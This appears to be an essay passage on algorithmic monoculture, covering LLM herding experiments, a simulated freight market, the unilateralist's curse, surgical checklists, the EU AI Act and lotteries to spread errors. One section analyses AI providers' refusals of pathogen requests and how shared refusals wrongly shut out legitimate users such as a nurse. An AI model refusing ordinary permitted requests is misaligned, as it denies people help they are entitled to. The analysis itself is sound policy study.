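In older theories of herding, investors copy what they see others do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* notes that language models can herd before anyone has acted, because they start with the same preferences. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites field evidence from Cao and colleagues that access to generative AI has produced a monoculture in cryptocurrency trading. It also cites theoretical work in which investors rely on the same imperfect signals and prices become less informative. Neither result shows whether AI traders herd more than people do under the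 same conditions.

Their own experiment is simpler than a market but does compare AI with people. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching a partner, and some earned one for differing. The people's partners were other people, and each model's partner was a separate copy of itself. The figures are the share of pairs that gave the same answer:

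| Reward | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

The models adapted more than the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* suggests, since their agreement fell by more than half when they were rewarded for differing. But they still gave the same answer far more often than people did. Two copies choosing at random among 50 cities would match only 2% of the time.

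Gemma 3 gave matching answers 93% of the time when it should have differed, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time. Models that reason in steps before answering did better on average. Having a model list many valid answers and then pick one at random also helped. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy made little difference on average, although it changed their written reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a firm should repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

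Copies are alike partly because developers want them to behave predictably. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and is meant to have final authority over Claude's other guidance and training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document. Copies of one version share the same training, so if that training instils a value badly, changing the number of copies won't help.

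### Fifty shippers and the same favourite

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* tests what happens when many agents make similar choices and capacity is limited. In its simulated freight market, 50 AI agents each had a load to send every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three of the 20 carriers, and if all three were full, the load didn't travel. Carriers that turned away work raised their prices.

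In the main version, all the agents used a GPT model and saw the full list of carriers. On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the simulated market. The top three carriers received 79% on average, but that share then fell to about 42%, compared with 18% for random choice. The favourite was soon full, and its rising price drove some agents to newer and cheaper carriers. This partly corrected the concentration, but the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and the shippers' gains from trade halved.

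When every shipper ranked the full list with the same fixed scoring formula, the carriers served only 23% of loads, compared with about 90% with the language models. The models' choices still varied enough to respond to the crowding, while the formula kept sending every shipper to the same few carriers.

Splitting the shippers among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clear effect. The top three carriers received 41% of first choices, compared with 46% without the mix, and five runs were too few to tell whether the difference was real. But in the naming experiment, pairing different models cut collisions from 27% to 9%. A likely reason is that the city a model picks most often is arbitrary, so it varies between models. In the freight market, the popular carrier offered a good combination of price and reliability, so models from all three companies tended to choose it. Buying from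 several vendors should therefore help more against arbitrary habits than against a shared and reasonable preference.

Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity worked better. The top three carriers' share fell to 29%, and the shippers' gains doubled, mostly because fewer loads went unserved. The agents could keep their common preferences as long as they could see when a carrier was filling up.

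The simulation probably exaggerates the initial pile-up, because all 50 agents had the same instructions apart from a stated priority such as low cost, whereas real firms would write their own. It also understates the harm a wrong shared judgment could do, because a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether it delivered.

### Correcting every copy at once

The best argument for accepting correlated failures is that a vendor can correct a shared system for everyone in one step. Schneier makes a version of this argument when he recommends putting all the eggs in one basket and guarding the basket. Experts who look after one system can also learn it thoroughly.

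Suppose a shared system has a fault that causes one wrong decision a day in each of 1,000 offices. Complaints from all the offices reach the same vendor, which finds the fault in five days, after 5,000 wrong decisions. If the offices had separate systems, perhaps only 100 would have a fault, but each would see just one complaint a day. If each took 60 days to recognise the pattern, together they would make 6,000 wrong decisions. The shared system does slightly less harm in total, even though far more offices fail on any one day.

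This advantage depends on someone noticing the fault. A crash is obvious, but a system that undervalues one kind of foreign certificate produces rejections that look ordinary, and no office reaches a different answer that might raise suspicion. If the vendor in the example took seven days instead of five, the advantage would disappear.

Correcting the system also doesn't undo what it has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file within about an hour and a half, but a computer that keeps restarting may not stay on long enough to receive a correction, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers restored many systems within hours, and that about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online ten days after the outage. Similarly, if a benefits agency's model wrongly stops a family's payment, correcting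 the model won't restart the payment unless someone reopens the case.

Updates can spread failures as well as corrections. The 2024 outage, for example, began with a routine update. A vendor can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small share of users first and waiting long enough for problems to appear. The delay leaves everyone else with the old fault for longer, so an urgent security fix may justify a shorter wait than a small gain in accuracy would.

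### Rehearsing a shared failure

An institution can test its exposure by listing everything its deciders have in common, including the model version, the instructions, the data feeds and the way updates arrive. It should then simulate the failure of each. One trial might corrupt a data feed, and another might introduce a form the system has never processed. The institution should record how many deciders fail together in each trial, because an average error rate or a correlation can hide the one trial in which they all fail.

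If the deciders compete for the same places or affect the same prices, the test has to run for several rounds, with realistic limits on capacity and with each decider able to see what it would see in practice. A single round can make the risk look too large or too small. The freight market looked worst on its first day and then partly recovered, while the ten funds would have looked safe until the first one sold.

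The institution should also switch the system off without warning and measure how long the offices take to resume work and how long they take to find and redo every affected decision. The vendor's promise of a quick fix doesn't cover either of these. If the offices no longer employ anyone who can decide a case by hand, the institution will find out while it can still switch the system back on.

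## Choosing what to hold fixed

If an institution finds that sharing one AI system leaves its offices too exposed to a single failure, it can stop sharing the system and still keep much of its uniformity. The offices could follow the same law, consider the same facts and offer the same appeal, but use different tools to reach a judgment. The institution therefore has to decide which parts of a decision should be the same everywhere.

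### Six levels of uniformity

The table uses ten invented banks that lend to small businesses.

| Level | What all ten banks share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | They lend to businesses that are likely to repay | What counts as evidence of that |
| Criteria | Income, debts and payment history count, and the owner's postcode doesn't | How much each one counts |
| Minimum standard | No loan may have repayments above 40% of income | How much stricter a bank chooses to be |
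| Procedure | Staff verify the accounts and let the applicant correct mistakes | The judgment at the end |
| Evaluator | One vendor's system scores every application | The records each bank enters, and its pass mark |
| Result | An applicant gets the same answer everywhere | How each bank reaches it |

Fixing one level usually still lets the others vary. The US sentencing guidelines fixed the criteria and narrowed the range of sentences, but judges' average sentences still differed by several months. Two banks with the same scoring system can reach different decisions about the same applicant if one has a higher pass mark. Conversely, ten banks with different systems could agree about nearly every applicant.

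Much of the dispute about uniform judgment is between people who have different levels in mind. When Sunstein compares courts to a lottery, he is complaining about results. Creel and Hellman object when one evaluator, or one arbitrary criterion, controls a whole sector, but not when a thousand employers share an aim or obey the same discrimination law. A person could agree with both views. The judges who rejected the 100-to-1 crack ratio objected to a criterion, and they could still have wanted their colleagues' sentences to match their own.

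Some disagreement remains after this sorting. Hedden and Raghavan think employers can share an evaluator without much harm, but Creel and Hellman disagree, even though both pairs are discussing the same level.

An institution can work down the table and stop when the remaining differences do too little harm to be worth removing. For the ten banks, a common aim, common criteria and a minimum standard may be enough. Some decisions need the same result everywhere, because one wrong answer anywhere is enough to cause the full harm.

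### When one yes is enough to do harm

Suppose someone asks ten AI systems for instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Each system refuses 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one provides the instructions is about 40%. To bring that down to 5%, each system would have to refuse about 99.5% of the time.

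This can happen even if the systems are not equally strict. If nine refuse 99.9% of the time and the tenth refuses only 60% of the time, the chance that someone gets the instructions is again about 40%. Making the nine strict systems even stricter would barely reduce that chance, because almost all of it comes from the tenth.

A single system can have the same problem if its refusals vary at random from one run to the next. A person who repeats the request ten times then also has a 40% chance of getting an answer. Uniform refusal therefore requires each system to be consistent over time and the systems to agree with each other.

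*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own judgment, the person most optimistic about the action decides for the whole group. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead. In a historical example, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

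In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The chance that at least one of them acts is

**P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ**

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, the chances are:

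| People who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The trouble in the model comes from letting the highest estimate decide, not from selfishness or bias. The highest of many estimates is usually too high, even when their average is accurate. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, given what everyone else thought the item was worth. AI companies have a further reason to be permissive, because a system that refuses less may attract more customers.

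### Ways to stop the most optimistic person deciding

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People who could act can share their information first, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes sharing the information is the dangerous act. They can also hold a majority vote or let one person decide for all. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's tendency to act too often.

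People who can't communicate can each demand stronger evidence before acting. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and true values average zero, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds about 1. An AI company that knows its rivals will receive the same request should also be stricter than if it were the only company.

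*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly think the unilateralist's curse applies to every kind of agent. An agent who allows for the curse can avoid much of it, but only if it knows roughly how many others could act and those others are equally careful. A company can't make up for a careless rival by raising its own threshold for acting.

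A vote raises the question of who should take part. Suppose three people are able to take an action that would affect millions. Two of the three want to take it, but nearly all of the millions are against it. A vote among the three would approve the action. Such a vote may also leave out people who never acquired the means to act because they thought the action was a bad idea. An agreement among AI companies about what to refuse would have both problems, which is a reason to involve people outside the industry.

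### When one yes gets someone a job

By the same arithmetic, independent judgments help people who need only one yes to get something they ought to have. If ten employers each have a 95% chance of rejecting a capable applicant, independently of one another, she has a 40% chance of at least one offer. If all ten follow a single verdict that has a 95% chance of going against her, her chance is 5%. As before, her gain may be another applicant's loss if the number of jobs is fixed.

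Bostrom and colleagues' model also shows that when an action is good, a few overly cautious people do no harm, because somebody else will probably go ahead.

The cases differ in how much harm a mistaken approval does and who suffers it. A bank that makes a bad loan loses its own money, and the banks that refused the loan usually lose little or nothing. A company whose AI system helps someone make a pathogen puts everyone at risk, including the customers of the companies that refused.

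Most requests to an AI system could be either harmless or dangerous, so refusing them has downsides too. Suppose 1,000 people each take a request to ten providers. One person intends serious harm and the other 999 have good reasons for asking. Each provider refuses the dangerous request 95% of the time and a legitimate one 5% of the time.

| | Ten independent verdicts | One shared verdict |
|---|---|---|
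| Chance that the dangerous request succeeds | 40% | 5% |
| Legitimate requests that every provider refuses | Almost none | About 50 |

The shared verdict prevents about 0.35 dangerous successes, on average, and shuts out 50 people with legitimate requests. It is worth having only if a dangerous success would be more than about 140 times as bad as shutting out one of those people. That is easily true of help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but probably not of help with picking a lock. If the providers' errors are partly correlated, the results will fall between the two columns.

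Under the opposite arrangement, every provider would have to approve a request. The dangerous request would almost never succeed, but about 40% of the legitimate ones would be refused by at least one provider. Bostrom and colleagues compare this veto to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution the other four support.

### A refusal that is wrong everywhere

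A refusal shared by every system can also be a mistake. If they all refuse to discuss lethal drug doses, a nurse trying to prevent an overdose has no other system to ask. As with other shared errors, the companies may not notice.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought nobody should leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Much of what people now call progress also began with someone who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives this historical record as the main reason to doubt that acting alone usually does harm.

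Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that a wider vote, including members of the public, might have supported Ellsberg. And even if acting alone has done more good than harm, that could be because people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to improve their decisions. None of these replies shows that acting alone has done more harm than good.

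The objection is strongest when people can reverse the action or limit its effects, because society can then learn from the attempt. It is weaker for an action like releasing a pathogen. A uniform refusal is therefore easiest to defend when it covers a short list of requests that could cause very large and irreversible harm. Even then, the companies need to give a legitimate researcher some way to challenge a refusal, since she can't try another provider.

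### Checklists in surgery

Uniform procedures are a milder requirement than uniform results, and some of the best evidence about them comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include checking the patient's identity and counting the sponges, but the surgeon still decides how to operate.

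*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The hospitals translated the checklist where necessary and adjusted it to their own routines, so even this uniform procedure allowed some local variation.

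The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and the staff knew that researchers were watching, so something other than the checklist may have contributed to the improvement. The teams also didn't always follow the procedure. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety measures that the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals in the three-month periods before checklists were adopted across the province with 106,370 afterwards. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to make a halving of deaths very unlikely, but its margin of error includes a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death.

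Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that sent the researchers a copy of their checklist, 79 used a version from the Canadian Patient Safety Institute, but how they used it may have varied much more. The province made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, but didn't require formal team training. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Leape, a Harvard public health researcher, doubts such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. There, the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete, though staff may have skipped items more often in the most dangerous emergencies.

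In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues report a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals that gives stronger evidence that the checklist can work. They introduced it in five surgical specialties, one after another, in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% of those in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. When the researchers counted every operation after the checklist was introduced, the fall was still 7.5 percentage points. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. With only five specialties, the random order couldn't balance everything, and the later operations included many more orthopaedic cases. The researchers adjusted for this, and the effect on complications remained.

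| Study | Design | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, before and after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 hospitals, random order of introduction | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

The studies defined and recorded complications differently, so the changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows. Together, the studies suggest that a uniform procedure can prevent harm when teams carry it out properly, but that requiring every team to report that it used the procedure may achieve little. Similarly, if an agency requires a person to review every AI recommendation, its records may show a review in every case even if the reviewers spend ten seconds on each.

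### Certification in aviation

Aviation regulators fix a minimum standard and leave much of the design to manufacturers. A regulator has to certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers on it. For an aircraft with more than 44 seats, for example, the manufacturer must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the exits. Manufacturers can meet this requirement with different cabin and door designs.

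It is hard to say how many lives aircraft certification has saved. Flying has become much safer over the decades, but engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same period, and no regulator has run a randomized trial comparing certified and uncertified aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a common standard can fail when one evaluator applies it for everyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the aircraft, and regulators elsewhere relied heavily on its work. The design included software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the aircraft within a day and European regulators followed, while the US agency waited until 13 March. Passengers elsewhere were safer because those regulators could still reach their own judgment. European regulators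 ran their own additional checks before letting the aircraft fly again.

### Common duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act doesn't require employers to use a particular system or to give the same applicant the same answer. In terms of the six levels, it fixes minimum standards and some procedures but leaves the evaluator and the result open.

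Suppliers of most hiring, education and credit systems assess their own compliance, while some biometric systems need an outside assessor, so no central body judges every system. European standards bodies are writing technical standards, and a company that follows them will normally count as complying with the duties they cover. The standards should make those duties mean much the same in different countries, but a weakness in a standard could affect every supplier that relies on it.

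None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), cites the late arrival of technical standards and of national arrangements for assessing systems as part of the reason for the delay. Companies were struggling to prepare for common duties without settled ways to show that they met them.

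The amendments also let the EU drop a duplicate requirement where another product law protects people at least as well. They go further for machinery, which moves mostly to its own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot and a hiring tool will therefore come under different laws but meet much the same minimum requirements.

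The high-risk duties apply to each system separately, so they don't cover systemic rejection. Ten hiring tools could all comply and still turn down the same people, and a regulator that checked each tool separately wouldn't find out.

For one kind of output, the EU has come closer to requiring every AI system to refuse. The amendments ban suppliers from offering AI systems intended to create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if its supplier hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Suppliers can choose the measures, such as removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output, so a trick that defeats one system's safeguards may fail on another's. But a person who wants such an image needs only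 one system that will make it, so how well the ban protects victims depends mainly on what regulators accept as adequate from the weakest supplier.

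## Building variation in where it protects people

Someone who needs only one yes from several decision-makers is safer when they make different mistakes. Human inconsistency has always provided some of this protection by accident. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) don't think this is enough, because social biases often make bad outcomes fall on the same marginalised groups. An institution that wants variation to protect people has to design it and then check that it works.

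### Drawing lots near the cutoff

The simplest method is a partial lottery. In the earlier example, three employers shared one score and each passed the top 60 of 100 applicants, so all three rejected the other 40. Suppose each employer instead passes the top 50 and draws lots to choose 10 of the next 20.

| Rank | Chance of passing at each employer | People all three reject, on average |
|---|---|---|
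| 1 to 50 | 100% | 0 |
| 51 to 70 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 71 to 100 | 0% | 30 |

Each employer still passes 60 people, but the share of people whom all three reject falls from 40% to 32.5%. Nearly nine of the ten people ranked 61 to 70 now pass with at least one employer, while about one of the ten ranked 51 to 60 is now rejected by all three.

How much an employer loses depends on how well the score predicts which people in the middle can do the job. On average, each employer passes five people from the lower ten in place of five from the upper ten. If 70% of the upper ten can do the job and 60% of the lower ten can, the employer passes an average of 0.5 fewer capable people out of every 60. If the number of jobs is fixed, the lottery changes who gets them but not how many people get them.

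The lottery fails if the vendor draws once and sends the result to all three employers, because 40 people then get no passes, just as before. The vendor's records would reveal a single draw because nobody in the middle would have a mixture of passes and rejections, whereas about three quarters of them would with separate draws. A lottery near the cutoff also doesn't help a good applicant who scores near the bottom, for example because the system misreads a foreign certificate.

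### Why fairness might require a lottery

Jain and colleagues base their argument on the philosopher John Broome's 1990 theory of fairness. For Broome, a person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her as a matter of fairness, for instance because she needs or deserves it. Two patients who are alike in every relevant way have equal claims to a single kidney. A hospital can't divide the kidney, but it can give each patient an equal chance of getting it, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. A doctor who simply picked one patient would give the other's claim no weight.

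Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims require equal chances, he thinks it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, which gives stronger claims better odds. Jain and colleagues suggest setting each person's chance in a draw at

**cᵢ / (sum of the claims of everyone still waiting)**

where cᵢ is the strength of that person's claim. Two patients with claims of 0.51 and 0.49 would have chances of 51% and 49%.

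The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. Suppose one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose only a finger. If the second patient wins the draw, the first has a serious complaint. Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery, as in the example of the three employers. People with the strongest claims are selected outright, and the lottery decides only among those near the cutoff.

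Hedden and Raghavan reject Broome's step from equal to unequal claims. They point out that he supports it only by saying that the alternative is implausible, and suggest that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, also thinks that Broome gives lotteries too much weight. He argues that the fairness of a lottery counts only after the fairness of the outcome, so a lottery can break a tie but can't justify passing over a stronger claim.

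Broome's theory also implies, oddly, that a hospital that threw the kidney away would be perfectly fair to both patients. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that candidates who all get the same amount of a good have been treated with perfect fairness, even if that amount is nothing. The reason to use the kidney must therefore come from something other than fairness, such as the value of saving a life, and a hospital would also have to weigh that value against the fairness of a lottery.

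Jain and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on Broome. Institutions rarely know how strong people's claims are. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 may differ only because of which past cases happened to be in the training data. A single employer that picks the higher score is still making the better bet. But if 100 employers all do the same, the person with 0.49 is rejected 100 times over a difference that may not be real. So even if Hedden and Raghavan are right about people whose claims clearly differ, there is a case for lotteries among people whom the evaluator can't tell apart.

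The argument doesn't extend to criminal trials. Defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals, so a court has to judge each case separately, and Jain and colleagues say that drawing lots for verdicts would be unfair.

### What a lottery costs on real records

Jain and colleagues tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The task was to choose a quarter of the people for help with finding work, aiming for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, only 63% of the choices were correct. In one lottery, the eighth with the highest risk got help automatically, and the next quarter drew lots for the remaining places. This lowered the share of correct choices by 0.8 percentage points.

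They also tried using a lottery where models disagreed. They trained 11 models, each on half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter got help. A lottery filled the remaining places, and a person's chance depended on how many models had placed them in the top quarter. The table shows the share of chosen people who stayed unemployed for a year or more.

| Type of model | Places filled by lot | No lottery | Lots where models disagree | Lots near the cutoff |
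|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Using disagreement had a smaller downside for all three model types, though the difference was tiny for logistic regression. The decision tree's results are also a warning. If retraining a model puts three quarters of the places in doubt, the institution should look for a more stable model before it draws lots.

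A lottery can reduce exclusion much more than it lowers the success rate. In one simulation with at least three deciders, a lottery lowered the expected success rate by 2%, while the share of people rejected by every decider fell by more than 20%.

### Several evaluators and algorithmic pluralism

Another way to create variety is for deciders to use different tools. *Algorithmic Pluralism*, by Jain and colleagues, defines pluralism as a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. It draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who imagines a society in which only warriors live well and a test at 16 decides who becomes one. Even if every child had the same training and the test were fair, a gifted musician who failed it would have no other way to live well.

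They list five things that could vary: the parts of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision procedures, the deciders and the opportunities that different people get. They argue that only the last is essential. They imagine a society with only one decider and one criterion, where a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% every year, so nobody is shut out for long. Conversely, ten employers with ten different tools provide no pluralism if all the tools favour the same few people.

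Counting vendors therefore doesn't measure pluralism, and a single firm can't tell from its own records whether other firms are rejecting the same people. If its tool rejects people with gaps in their employment, the firm may not be concerned, but if every other firm's tool does the same, people who stopped work to care for a child will be rejected everywhere. So Jain and colleagues also want US regulators to collect data on rejections across a whole sector.

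Employers can create real differences by choosing different criteria or training aims, such as hiring from the local community. But each employer must then build and test its own tool, or pay a vendor to adapt one. Many small employers can't afford that, so a vendor that serves many of them may be better placed to supply the variety.

### Training models to make different mistakes

*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a vendor with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. It gives mathematical proofs but no tests on real decisions.

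The most direct method is to divide the data. Suppose a model trained on a random sample has a probability q of being wrong about a particular person. If k models learn from separate samples of that size, the probability that they are all wrong is

**qᵏ**

If q is 20%, three models all fail that person 0.8% of the time. But three full samples require three times as many records. If the vendor divides the records it already has, each model is trained on fewer and will probably be less accurate. Dividing them can still be worthwhile. In the simple case where some available model would be right about everyone, the worst-case limit on the chance that two models trained on separate halves both fail is lower than the limit on the chance that one model trained on all the records fails.

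The vendor can also train repeatedly on the same data with a new random seed each time. This helps if a mistake came from an unlucky seed, but not if it came from the data. The paper proves a guarantee for algorithms that are stable in a particular sense: with the seed fixed, two different samples give different answers about a person with a probability of at most ρ. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the probability that k runs all fail that person is at most

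**(2q + √ρ)ᵏ**

With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, all three runs fail together at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of samples. Stability produces variety here because, if the answer depends mainly on the seed and the algorithm is usually right, most seeds must lead to the right answer, and each new seed is another chance to get one that does. Algorithms this stable need so much data that the paper recommends dividing the data instead, unless the vendor wants stability for another reason.

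Neither method can make up for information missing from the shared data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, while a sample of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. If the sample includes no such people, every model trained on it may reject them. Overall accuracy won't reveal this failure, and neither will test cases from the same source if they have the same gap. The vendor has to find out who is missing from its records and test the models on those people.

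Sharing a foundation model also raises the risk that several systems all fail the same person. Suppose half of the foundation models a vendor might choose lead to a 40% chance of error about a person, and the other half lead to no errors. Three systems built on separately chosen foundation models all fail that person 0.8% of the time. If they share one, all three fail 3.2% of the time, even though each system's average error rate is still 20%.

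### Combining people and AI systems

Adding people to a group of AI systems can bring in variation that adding more AI systems may not. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined doctors' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases. They used 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors on an online platform, and asked each of five language models for its five most likely diagnoses in each case.

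Software matched the different names for each illness to a standard medical code. It then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. If a doctor lists a blood clot first and pneumonia second, and a model lists pneumonia first and heart failure second, pneumonia ranks first with 1.5 points. The researchers also weighted the lists by accuracy, which they measured on cases with known answers. Each model had its own weight, but all the doctors shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

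The mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, but adding one doctor still improved the results. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped the doctors slightly.

This happens because the models and doctors make different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual doctors named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and usually put it first. The models also named the correct diagnosis in many of the cases where doctors missed it. A less accurate partner can therefore be useful if it tends to be right when the other is wrong.

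All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Better models probably leave doctors less to add, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison with its current system. Written cases also leave out what a doctor might notice by examining the patient, so doctors could contribute more in practice.

Giving doctors access to a model does not by itself combine their judgment with the model's. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. The median score was 76% for those who could consult a language model and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it apparently made little use of its better answers. How the model presents its advice may matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large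 language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a statistically significant improvement, but the choice of format had a large effect.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and copy the model. To prevent this, the hospital can have them record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, which means paying for a full human judgment in every case. If it can't afford that, it can hide the model's answer from them in a random sample of cases. If doctors disagree with the model much more often when they can't see its answer, they are probably deferring to it in the other cases.

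### Appealing to a different decider

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the second decider doesn't repeat it. Suppose an agency's AI system wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 valid claims, and all 100 people appeal. If the system always gives the same answer for the same file, rerunning it will produce the same 100 refusals. A reviewer who also wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, but whose errors are independent of the system's, will correct about 90 of the refusals. A reviewer who repeats 60 of the system's mistakes will correct only 40.

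Running a language model again may produce a different answer, but like retraining with a new seed, it can only correct an unlucky result, not supply missing information. The person whose assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee would probably lose again before any reviewer who saw only the form. The second decider should therefore return to the original evidence, let the claimant add to it, and form a view before seeing the first decision. If the second decider is an AI system, the agency should choose one with different training data and a different foundation model, and use past cases to check how many mistakes the two deciders share.

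Appeals also give invalid claims a second chance. Suppose the agency also receives 1,000 invalid claims, and the system wrongly approves 100 and refuses 900. If all 900 people appeal, the independent reviewer will wrongly approve another 90. The appeals then replace 90 wrongful refusals with 90 wrongful payments, leaving the total number of mistakes unchanged. That is a good exchange if losing support harms a person more than a wrongful payment harms the agency. If fewer people with invalid claims appeal, there will be fewer wrongful payments.

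If few appeals succeed, the first decisions may be good, or the reviewers may be upholding whatever they see. The agency can find out which by adding some cases with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should also have them check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed, since the people who most need help may be the least able to ask for a review.

### Pooling judgments in an ensemble

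An ensemble combines several evaluators' judgments before anyone decides, which can select better people than letting each evaluator decide separately. To build an ensemble like Zöller and colleagues' mixed groups, an institution needs every evaluator's judgment of every case, a way to put those judgments on a common scale, and enough cases with known outcomes to decide how much weight to give each evaluator.

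Hedden and Raghavan point out that an ensemble can also discourage people from gaming a test. Suppose coaching would raise an applicant's score on one of five tests by ten points, while learning the job would raise her score on all five by three points each. If employers use only the coached test, coaching helps her more. If they average all five, coaching adds two points and learning the job adds three.

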